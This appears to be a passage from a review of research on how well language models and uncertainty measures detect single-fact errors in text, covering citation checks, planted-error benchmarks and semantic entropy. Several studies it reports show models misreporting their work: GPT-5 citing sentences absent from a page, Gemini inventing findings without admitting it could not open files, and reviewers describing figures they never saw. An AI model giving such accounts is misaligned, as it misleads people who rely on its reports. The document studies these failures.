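A score of 29/30 doesn't show that the checker found the error. The checker might have accepted the false claim about Ammann and rejected a correct one, such as the depth of the girders, for lack of evidence. Someone who wants to correct the text needs to know which claims were rejected, and whether the checker found evidence against each one or found nothing.

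A perfect score can be misleading too. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combined facts about different people called Dick Hanley as if they were one man. FActScore checks each claim separately, and Wikipedia supported them all, so the paragraph scored 100%.

### The right case, the wrong page

In 2023 a New York judge punished two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Searching a legal database can catch most invented cases. It is harder to notice when a real case doesn't support the statement it is cited for. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models can detect this second kind of error. The models received a passage with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page. They therefore only had to judge whether that text supported the statement,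 without splitting the passage into claims or searching for sources.

Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs and planted errors of three kinds:

- **Easy:** the citation points to a case from an unrelated document.
- **Medium:** the citation points to another case that the same document cites elsewhere. Only the court opinions included enough context for this.
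- **Hard:** the citation points to the right case but the wrong page, such as 112 instead of 105.

The hard errors change only a page number, so they are single-fact errors in the strictest sense. Verma tested 14 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. For hard errors, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Recall was 16 to 63 percentage points lower for hard errors than for easy ones, depending on the model and the type of document.

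Verma then added instructions to check the page itself. The models had to confirm that any quoted words appeared there, and to reject a page that was merely about the right topic. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without an extended period of reasoning before it answered:

| GPT-5.4 | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | Correct citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
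| Opinions, no reasoning | 99.6% | 48.5% | 15.6% |
| Opinions, no reasoning, page check | 99.9% | 66.3% | 22.6% |
| Opinions, reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Opinions, reasoning, page check | 99.9% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Briefs, no reasoning | 97.7% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| Briefs, no reasoning, page check | 99.8% | 91.0% | 24.2% |
| Briefs, reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Briefs, reasoning, page check | 99.6% | 89.0% | 21.1% |

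Reasoning raised recall without adding false alarms. The page check also raised recall, but with it about one in five correct citations were wrongly flagged, and most citations in a real brief are presumably correct.

The page check helped all 14 set-ups catch more hard errors, by 10 to 28 points in opinions and 7 to 36 points in briefs. It also raised their false positive rates by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the models became more sceptical in general rather than more selective. That seems a little too harsh for some of them. In court opinions, d′ rose from 1.39 to 1.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.37 to 1.48 for GPT-5.4 with reasoning, but fell from 1.41 to 1.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are rough, because only citations with a page number can contain a hard error, while the false positive rate covers all correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 5% of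 the correct citations in opinions, but even with the page check it missed nearly half of the hard errors.

The models' explanations were often false as well. One passage quoted a court as writing that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that isn't on that page. For about two thirds of the hard errors it missed, its explanation included a false claim that the page explicitly contained supporting text. A lawyer reading such an explanation would have little reason to check further.

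An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors without a language model. In 92% of GPT-5's misses where the passage quoted the case word for word, the quotation was not on the cited page. However, the search would also flag quotations that a lawyer had shortened or adapted.

Some of the planted errors may not be errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same statement. Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The models' true recall may therefore be somewhat higher than measured. Stronger models have also come out since GPT-5.4.

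### Looking things up in an incomplete record

A citation can also be wrong because it is out of date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents. The publisher's index lists which documents have replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the old document after the new one had replaced it.

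Four language models then reviewed the answers. They received the title, date and abstract of both documents, with sentences about the replacement removed from the abstracts. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the model's stated reason was that another document had replaced the cited one.

When the models also received the correct index entry, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. But a plain look-up in the index, without any language model, catches all 48 and raises no false alarms. To find out what the models added, Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that 24 of the outdated documents appeared to be still in force. These are the numbers of errors caught among those 24:

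| | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Plain look-up | | 0 | 0 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In most of the cases they missed, the models approved the answer without comment, although they had been given the evidence. The same thing happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a different half of the replacements. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" hardly helped.

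After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of the models again caught most of the errors they had missed because of it, but false alarms also returned. The test included 48 correct answers citing documents that a later document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly flagged none of these when given the incomplete record without the warning, but flagged 8 and 6 respectively with it, the same numbers as with no record. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on their own reading, instead of weighing the two against each other.

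When reading on their own, the models may have relied largely on how similar the two documents looked. Without a record, Gemma caught 29 of the 33 replacements in which the old and new titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of the 15 in which they differed. All the updates that the models mistook for replacements also had nearly identical titles. This could make the models less reliable on contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the original. The test covered only whole documents, so it doesn't show how models would handle a single outdated clause.

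Running the look-up and GPT-5.5 separately would have caught more errors here than showing GPT-5.5 the incomplete record. The look-up catches the 24 errors whose entries survive in that record, and GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the other 24 from the texts alone. Together they would have caught 47 of 48, compared with 33 when GPT-5.5 saw the incomplete record. However, someone would have to check GPT-5.5's 8 false alarms on the 48 updated documents by hand.

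## Language models asked to find the error

The simplest way to check a text with a language model is to paste it into a chatbot and ask what is wrong. The model then has no source or search results to compare the text with, only the large amount it learned in training. A large model would probably answer Leon Moisseiff if asked who designed the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but it might not object to a paragraph that credits Othmar Ammann.

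### Knowing a fact and noticing an error

A direct question makes checking easier for a model because it singles out one detail. The bridge paragraph contains about 15 claims, and a model looking for an error has to compare each of them with what it learned, without being told which one to check.

The wrong name also affects how the model processes the words after it. Models learn from text that is mostly consistent: if an article names an engineer in its second sentence, the rest will usually fit that name. Models also give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in a text, even irrelevant ones, an effect called contextual entrainment. Both tendencies help a model continue a text, but they may also make it less likely to notice an error there.

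*When Context Misleads* (2026) suggests that a language model can encode an inconsistency without reacting to it. The study used material from three psychological experiments on incoherent Dutch texts. People can read such texts without noticing the problem, apparently because they lose track of who did what. Ten language models showed similar illusions, but when the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, they found information about whether a text was coherent. The inconsistencies were all within the texts, so the study doesn't show what happens when a text contradicts a fact that the model learned in training.

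Questions like the one about Moses are closer to that case. Asking how many animals Moses took on the Ark assumes that Moses took them, an assumption linguists call a false presupposition. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines whether models reject such assumptions, and whether the wording or the likelihood of the scenario affects this. As the title indicates, the models struggled to reject them when the stakes were high.

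A model may also miss an error because it doesn't know the correct fact. Speckmann and Unkelbach could largely rule this out for people because they tested the key facts separately. Without such a test, a model that misses "Ammann" may have known the right name and not noticed the wrong one, or it may never have learned who designed the bridge.

### One wrong term in a science answer

*ReFACT* contains 1,001 questions and answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. Google's Gemma 2 model planted the errors. In 474 answers it replaced a term with a wrong one, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA" in a statement about what cells copy. In the other 527 it negated a statement, as when "a very small chance" became "no chance". Human annotators then kept only the changes that were false but fitted the context. In a batch of 400, they kept a little under 60%.

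In the first task, nine models from 2024 and early 2025 had to determine whether an answer contained a factual error. In the second, they received only faulty answers and had to identify the wrong words. The table shows five of the models. The false positive rates are calculated from accuracy and recall, assuming that half of the answers in the first task were faulty.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Replaced terms located | Negated statements located |
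|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 66% | 32% | 47% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 41% | 17% | 7% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 75% | 33% | 46% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 58% | 28% | 46% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 90% | 56% | 13% | 69% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so even the best of these models was not very reliable. Llama 3.3 70B caught 90% of the faulty answers, but only because it flagged more than half of the correct ones too.

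Llama probably reached many of its correct verdicts for the wrong reason. Even if all the faulty answers it missed contained a replaced term, it must have flagged nearly 80% of such answers, but it located the wrong term in only 13% of them.

Part of that shortfall comes from strict scoring. A model's selection counted only if the text it shared with the true error made up at least half of all the text the two covered together, so a model that marked a whole sentence failed when the error was a single word. For negations, the target was the whole sentence, which is easier to match. GPT-4o located negations much more often than replaced terms, but the real difference may therefore be smaller. Only five of the nine models did better on negations. However, Laban and colleagues found a similar gap in SummEdits, where the scoring didn't favour negations, so it is probably at least partly real.

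*ReFACT* includes an analysis of 5,826 cases in which models picked the wrong words as the error. About 61% of these selections were unrelated in meaning to the actual error, and 91% didn't overlap with it at all. Many were prominent scientific terms or names. A person who checked one of these selections would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the text is fine.

A third task gave the models text with the wrong term marked and asked them to supply the right one. GPT-4o did best but gave the original term only 28% of the time. Correct synonyms counted as failures, but the result still suggests that the models often couldn't identify the correct term. The researchers left negations out of this task because undoing them was so easy. GPT-4o's overall score of 54% is an average across all of these tasks, not the share of errors it detects.

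Showing models the correct and faulty answers side by side didn't reliably help them find the error. GPT-4o picked out the faulty answer 60% of the time, whereas it judged single answers correctly 67% of the time. Six of the nine models were less accurate with two answers than with one, though Gemma 3 12B improved from 65% to 71%. In SummEdits, by contrast, GPT-4 did much better when it saw the unedited summary, but it knew which version was correct and also had the source document.

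### Errors that newspaper editors missed

More recently, *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, by researchers at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, classified 234 corrections that the company's newspaper printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 were for wrong words, 79 for wrong numbers, 30 for whole phrases and four for grammar.

The researchers then planted similar errors in other Nikkei articles. One altered article said that SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm for about 300 million yen, when the price was about 3 trillion. The test had 1,200 texts, 100 of them unaltered. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 six worked examples and asked it to mark the wrong words without searching the web.

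When GPT-5.4 was asked to mark the wrong words, 78.7% of the words it marked were wrong (precision), but it found only 38.8% of the wrong words (recall), for an F1 of 52.0%. When it was asked to copy out the faulty sentences instead, it found 46.1% of them, but its precision fell to 41.7%. Worked examples raised F1 for marking words only slightly, from 47.6% with none to between 51% and 52% with five to ten.

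The precision depends heavily on how many texts contained an error, and nearly all of them did. If only 50 texts in 1,000 had an error, with one wrong word in each, GPT-5.4 would catch about 19 of them. If it also raised as many false alarms per text as before, it would mark about 96 correct words, so only one mark in six would be right.

GPT-5.4 did far worse on real errors, where its F1 for marking words fell to 16.9%. The researchers tested it on 147 of the printed corrections, leaving out errors in charts and tables and those that couldn't be fixed by replacing a word. One likely reason for the low score is that reporters and editors had already removed most of the obvious errors before publication. Many of the remaining errors also concern details that few documents mention, such as a company's capital or a manager's name, so the model may never have learned the correct information.

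The results by difficulty support this explanation. The researchers sorted the planted errors by what a reader would need to detect them. GPT-5.4 did best on errors that a reader could detect from the surrounding text alone, such as a chain of shops that "decreased" from 306 branches to 693. Most of the errors also required knowledge of the world, and it did much worse on those. One article, for instance, said a private banker had worked for Barack Obama, when the banker had really worked for Donald Trump.

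The researchers repeated the test with articles from Wikinews, a free news site, and broke down the results by type of error:

| Type of error | Number among the 234 corrections | GPT-5.4's F1 on planted errors in Wikinews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 57 | 43.7% |
| Wrong Chinese character with the same sound | 23 | 40.8% |
| Opposite word | 14 | 41.2% |
| Wrong number with the right number of digits | 29 | 37.3% |
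| Wrong date | 24 | 34.0% |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 70.2% |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | 57.1% |

Errors in the number of digits or the unit are easier to find because they often produce absurd values. If an article gives the world record for human body weight as 635 grams, anyone can tell it is wrong without knowing the record. A wrong date or a wrong number of a plausible size gives no such clue.

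The easy types of error are rare in text written by language models. The researchers also examined 245 wrong answers by models to general questions and 375 wrong numerical answers from a hallucination benchmark. Only one had a wrong number of digits, a wrong unit or a same-sounding character. Most of the wrong numbers had the right number of digits, and many of the wrong names were of the same kind as the right one, such as one former Japanese prime minister for another. AI-written errors might therefore be harder for GPT-5.4 to detect than the planted ones in this test.

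Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4, and they have presumably learned more of these facts. Web search would help more with the obscure ones, because a page may state the company's capital even if no model has learned it. The Nikkei researchers left search out to test what a model can do alone.

### Readiness to object

Models can usually classify a one-word error when they are given the original sentence alongside the altered one. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested this with HalluVerse25, which has 3,116 such pairs in English, Arabic and Turkish. They asked models to label each error as concerning an entity, a relation or the sentence as a whole. In English, GPT-4o correctly labelled 99% of the entity errors and 95% of the relation errors, such as a war that turned "with Japan" instead of "against Japan".

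The comparison reveals the error, so these figures don't measure detection. The figures for entity errors may also overstate the models' ability. GPT-4o correctly labelled only 52% of the whole-sentence errors in English and labelled most of the rest as entity errors, so it seems to have used that label by default.

Models that see only one version of a text differ greatly in how readily they report an error. For *SciHallu*, Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) collected 62,596 paragraphs from scientific papers published between 2018 and 2021. GPT-4o mini introduced errors into about three quarters of them, altering words, sentences or the whole paragraph. In the rest, it made small edits that kept the meaning. Six fairly small models then classified paragraphs as containing an error or not.

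The table shows how four of them did on the word-level errors. The last column gives their sensitivity, d′, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Word-level errors caught | Correct paragraphs wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 3% | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 8B | 95% | 93% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% | 48% | 1.30 |
| Phi-4 14B | 82% | 26% | 1.56 |

DeepSeek-Qwen 8B caught the most errors of the four models, but it was the worst checker because it flagged almost everything. Mistral 7B caught only about a quarter of the errors but was far better at telling paragraphs with errors from those without. Recall alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a checker.

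Subtler errors would probably be harder to find. GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of each altered paragraph, and Hossain and colleagues mostly preferred the versions that differed most in meaning from the original. A version could contain any number of changes, so many of the word-level errors aren't single-fact errors. When the models also had to identify the level of the error, none correctly labelled more than 3% of the word-level ones.

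### Reviewing and checking

A person who asks a model to review a text may assume that the model will also check it for errors. Alharbi (2026) tested this in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* by having two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The manuscripts contained 145 planted errors, each of which contradicted something else in the same manuscript. For example, one abstract reported a program as 2.5 times faster, while the results gave 2.25 times.

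When asked for an ordinary review, the models pointed out 12.1% of the errors. A lack of outside knowledge can't explain the low rate, because the evidence was in the manuscript or its figures. Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the faulty statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, and 36% of the contradictory numbers. Qwen caught only 1% of the contradictory numbers. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as accuracy that "degrades" in the text but improves in the tables.

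Adding an instruction to compare the abstract with the results, and the text with the tables and figures, raised the overall detection rate to 22.2%, which still left more than three quarters of the planted errors undetected. The instruction may also have increased the models' false alarms, as happened with the students in Kamas and colleagues' experiment who only looked for errors. Alharbi's figures cover only the planted errors, so they don't show whether it did.

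About half of the reviews that the models wrote from text alone described figures they hadn't received. When the models received the figures, they caught fewer errors and gave higher scores. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. The models' averages for every group were between 7.0 and 8.1.

Stronger models asked directly to find errors also missed most of those planted in *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers. Each version has one planted error that undermines one of the paper's main claims, and some papers appear twice, with different errors. Five models could each name up to ten suspicious passages per paper, starting with the most serious. GPT-5 listed the planted error first in 9.0% of cases and anywhere in its list in 39.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found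 21.5% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%.

These rates are low partly because of how the errors were chosen. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted them, and Xi and colleagues removed any that the same model could then find. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors passed this and the other filters. The errors are also flaws in a paper's reasoning or method, which require a different kind of checking from a wrong name.

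GPT-5 listed an average of 8.5 passages per paper, so a reader would have to check about 22 passages for every planted error it found. Claude and Gemini listed fewer passages but also found fewer errors, so the figure was at least about 25 for Claude and 19 for Gemini. Some of the passages without planted errors may contain real flaws from the published paper.

### Longer documents

A longer text has more details to check and more distance between contradictory statements. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by planting 4,123 errors in 973 Chinese financial documents from 2025, including research reports, tenders and contracts. Some errors are absurd, such as the date April 31, and others are inconsistencies, such as a tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another. A model got credit only if it copied out the right sentence and named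 the right type of error.

They also made a small English set, with 56 documents and 198 errors, to test GPT-5. Some Qwen models can reason at length before answering, and He and colleagues tested them with this feature on and off.

| Model | Documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 38% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | Chinese | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | Chinese | 51% | 38% |
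| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | English | 17% | 38% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | English | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | English | 57% | 50% |

Reasoning raised both recall and precision, so Qwen didn't just flag more text as wrong. In *ReFACT*, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 71% to 64% when the researchers gave it worked examples and asked it to think step by step. Gemma wasn't trained to reason the way Qwen3 was, which may explain the difference. The errors differed too. Reasoning can help a model detect that two tax rates don't match, but it can't supply a scientific term the model never learned.

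GPT-5 still missed half of the errors, and more than two fifths of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o's recall on the Chinese documents looks better, but it may have had an advantage because it also wrote and screened the planted errors. It also raised many false alarms. When numbers disagreed with each other, it caught 60% of the errors, but only 9% of its flags were right.

Two second-year finance students also checked 100 of the Chinese documents. Their recall was between 44% and 61%, depending on the kind of error, and their precision was at least 83% for every kind. They missed a similar share of errors to GPT-5 on different documents, but following up their flags would waste much less time.

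Scores fell sharply for the longest documents. The best F1 of any model was about 60% for industry research reports, which are among the shortest, and below 10% for bond prospectuses. Length may not be the only reason, because prospectuses also differ from research reports in their content and the errors they are likely to contain. The set of very long documents is also small, with 24 documents and 83 errors.

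The position of an error may also matter. He and colleagues divided each document into a beginning, middle and end, and six of nine models did worst on errors in the middle. Qwen3 14B, for example, scored 22.7% at the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end. The pattern is plausible, because other researchers have found that models use information in the middle of a long text less well. But several of the models found very few errors in any part of the documents, and the comparison didn't include GPT-4o or GPT-5.

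Asking narrower questions can help models find more of the errors in a long document, but it can also lead to more false reports. He and colleagues asked the Qwen models and a related one about one type of error at a time instead of all 15 together. Average recall rose from 28% to 37%, while precision fell from 37% to 16%. When asked about wrong units, for example, the models seem to have reported some whether or not there were any.

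### Invented findings

Models can report errors in words that don't appear in the document. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversal of meaning ("robust" became "fragile") and an absurd phrase, often "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

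| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large batches | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, Gemini filled its reports with errors it had made up, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". None of these phrases appears in the papers. The reports looked like the accurate ones, with page numbers and explanations, and didn't mention any difficulty reading the papers.

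Parekh and colleagues' own numbers cast doubt on their explanation that Gemini's performance collapsed under a growing load. Gemini found 15 of the 21 errors (71%) in one of the small batches, which had seven papers, but only 3% when it received 48 papers in six batches of eight. One extra paper per batch can hardly explain that fall, though the load might have built up if all the batches were part of one conversation.

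A simpler explanation is that Gemini never read most of the papers in the large batches. In every test it received web links and had to fetch the documents itself. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate overload from failed downloads. They also tested only one model, once. The invented findings are a problem either way, since a person who receives such a report can't tell that the model failed to open the files.

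Across the single papers and small batches, Gemini found nine of the 12 absurd phrases, six of the 12 reversals and six of the 12 misspellings. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but other studies have also found that nonsense is easier to catch than a plausible wrong detail. Only the reversals resemble single-fact errors, and they don't involve swapped names or numbers.

An ordinary text search could have automatically rejected the invented findings, including the one about the telepathic squirrel, because each depends on certain words appearing in a certain paper. The search can't check whether words that do appear in the paper are wrong, so it would still accept a finding that flags a correct name as an error.

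Some of the unexpected errors that models report are real. In one of the single papers, Gemini reported six errors, none of them planted. Parekh and colleagues didn't have an expert check whether the paper contained them. They cite an earlier study of long technical documents in which models also flagged unaltered passages. On review, most of those turned out to be genuine errors by the original writers.

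## Signals from the model that wrote the text

Someone with access to the model that wrote a sentence can see how close the model came to writing a different one, which the sentence itself doesn't show. A model that credits the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to Othmar Ammann may have given his name a probability of 95%, or it may have given his name 40% and Leon Moisseiff's almost as much.

Researchers have looked for signs of error in the probability of each word, the agreement between repeated answers, the number of different meanings among those answers, and the model's internal activity. None of these methods needs a source document or a web search. Most assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong, which is often true, but not when the model has learned an error as fact.

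### The probability of each word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program picks one. The simplest warning sign is how improbable the chosen token was:

surprise(xᵢ) = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the chosen token and x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. A related measure, entropy, takes in all the candidates at that point:

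H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain why the probabilities a model assigns to words should help to find errors. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", it has little information about the person and spreads the probability over many professions, so the one it writes is quite likely to be wrong.

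A correct word can be improbable because the sentence had many true continuations. After "Leon Moisseiff, a", the text could go on with "New York engineer", "bridge designer" or "consultant", and each gets only part of the probability. Rare names can also be correct but improbable, because they appear too seldom in the model's training data. A checker that flags improbable words therefore flags correct names along with wrong ones.

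Averaging surprise over a name's tokens can also make a wrong name look safer than it is, because the later tokens are almost fully predictable from the first. Suppose "Othmar" had a probability of 2% and "Ammann" after it had 99%. The surprise is 3.9 for the first name and 0.01 for the surname, so the average is 1.96. Using the highest value instead avoids this but makes false alarms on rare first names more likely.

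AUC is the usual measure of how well such scores separate wrong items from correct ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Word probabilities are much better at revealing errors in single-detail answers than in long ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested entropy on answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The AUC was 0.94 on trivia questions, where the answer is a single detail, and 0.74 on the names, dates and other details in long answers.

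### Asking the same question again

Many companies don't let users see the probabilities inside their models. SelfCheckGPT gets round this by comparing a model's answer with other answers by the same model:

1. The model answers a question. This is the text to check.
2. The model answers the same question 20 more times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
3. A language model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 others. It gives 0 if the other answer supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the result is unclear.
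4. The average of these 20 values is the sentence's score:

S(i) = (1/N) × Σₙ xᵢₙ

Here xᵢₙ is the value for sentence i and repeated answer n, and N is 20. The idea is that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will change from one answer to the next.

Comparing a text with repeated answers from the same model takes a lot of computing. The GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues checked had eight sentences on average, so each needed 20 more biographies and about 160 comparisons. Four repeats worked nearly as well as 20. Manakul and colleagues also tried comparisons that need less computing, including BERTScore, an entailment model and a simple word count. The word count gives a sentence a high suspicion score if one of its words rarely appears in the other answers. It did surprisingly well for such a crude method, and it suits single-fact errors because one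 odd name is enough to raise the score.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Repeated answers can differ in wording without disagreeing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all answer a question in the same way, but ordinary entropy treats them as three different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first:

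1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. Another language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. A program estimates the probability of each group, P(c), by adding up the probabilities of its answers. If the model doesn't reveal these, the program uses the share of the ten answers that fall in the group.
4. The semantic entropy is SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), with the sum running over the groups.

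Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. But the method can group answers wrongly. In one example, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so the model looked uncertain about a date it had given consistently.

A long text needs an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different things. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then collect three new answers to each question and calculate the entropy of the set formed by those answers and the original claim. On 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4, this worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

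Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that vary by chance. In their example, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. In a medical report, that one wrong letter would be a single-fact error that few readers could catch.

### Ten answers about the bridge

Suppose a program asks a model ten times who designed the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The table shows three possible outcomes. The disagreement score is the one SelfCheckGPT uses, but with ten repeats instead of 20.

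| Ten answers | Name in the text | Disagreement score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Ammann, 4 Moisseiff | Ammann (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 6 Ammann, 4 Moisseiff | Moisseiff (correct) | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 10 Ammann | Ammann (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 Moisseiff | Moisseiff (correct) | 0 | 0 |

When the answers split 6 to 4, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. This is a fairly weak warning, since ten different names would give 2.30. The entropy is also the same whichever name is in the text, so it is a reason to look the designer up, but it doesn't show whether the name is wrong. The disagreement score is higher for the correct name, because most of the repeated answers are wrong.

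When all ten answers are Ammann, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 and none of them contradicts the text. A model that gave the right name all ten times would get the same scores. More repeats wouldn't help, because the model would keep giving the same wrong name. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect consistent errors, such as those a model learned from its training data.

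A model could well make an error like Ammann's name consistently. Much of the writing about the bridge concerns its collapse, which Ammann investigated, so a model may have learned a strong connection between Ammann and the bridge.

### When someone else wrote the text

These signals measure the model's own uncertainty, so they are less useful for checking words the model didn't choose. Suppose a model correctly names Moisseiff and an editor later changes the name to Ammann. If the model is then asked for the name ten times, it still outputs Moisseiff each time. The semantic entropy is 0 despite the error, because it is calculated from those ten answers and not from the edited text.

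A disagreement score would catch this edit, because all ten answers contradict the text. But SelfCheckGPT normally repeats the original request instead of asking about one detail, and a long answer by another writer contains many correct details that the model would never have mentioned. The repeated answers don't support those details, so correct sentences look suspicious too.

Word probabilities also lose much of their value when they come from a model other than the one that wrote the text. Manakul and colleagues compared average surprise with human ratings of how inaccurate each GPT-3 biography was. The correlation was 0.57 with GPT-3's own probabilities but only 0.22 with LLaMA 30B's. When they used the highest surprise in each sentence instead of the average, the correlation fell from 0.58 with GPT-3 to −0.23 with LLaMA. They think this is because models write differently. LLaMA can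 give an ordinary phrase a low probability just because it would have worded the phrase another way.

### HalluEntity

Many tests of these signals score whole sentences or answers, which doesn't show whether a method can find the one wrong name in a paragraph. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies by ChatGPT with a label for every detail. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is labeled correct and the place wrong. The researchers took claims that people had already checked for FActScore, used GPT-4o to match each verdict to the words in the text, and corrected the matches by hand.

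The set has 18,785 of these units, which Yeh and colleagues call entities, and 15% of them are wrong. The entities include ordinary words such as "he" and "on", which always count as correct.

Yeh and colleagues tested five scores based on word probabilities. Besides surprise and entropy, they used three that try to take account of meaning or context:

- **CCP** looks at the ten likeliest alternatives to each word and compares those that mean the same with those that contradict it. This should prevent false alarms about harmless differences in wording.
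- **SAR** gives a word more weight if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence.
- **Focus** scores only keywords, mainly names and numbers. It corrects for how rare a word is in general, and it passes suspicion on from earlier words to later ones that the model connects with them.

The table gives the results when Llama 3 8B processed the biographies, with each score's threshold set to maximize F1. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

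| Score | AUC | Precision | Recall | Correct entities wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.57 | 18% | 74% | 60% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% | 76% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% | 25% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% | 19% |

Surprise and entropy wrongly flagged most of the correct entities. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) separated correct from incorrect entities so poorly that its best F1 score came from flagging everything. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) raised fewer false alarms but missed half of the errors. SAR weights each word by how much deleting it changes the measured meaning of the sentence, which gives many names too little weight. For example, deleting "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" hardly changes the measured meaning.

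Focus did best, but its AUC overstates how well it detects wrong names. It gives words like "he" and "on" a score of zero, which raises the AUC because these words are always correct. It missed few wrong names but flagged many correct ones, including the film title *A Bronx Tale* in a passage where the title was accurate.

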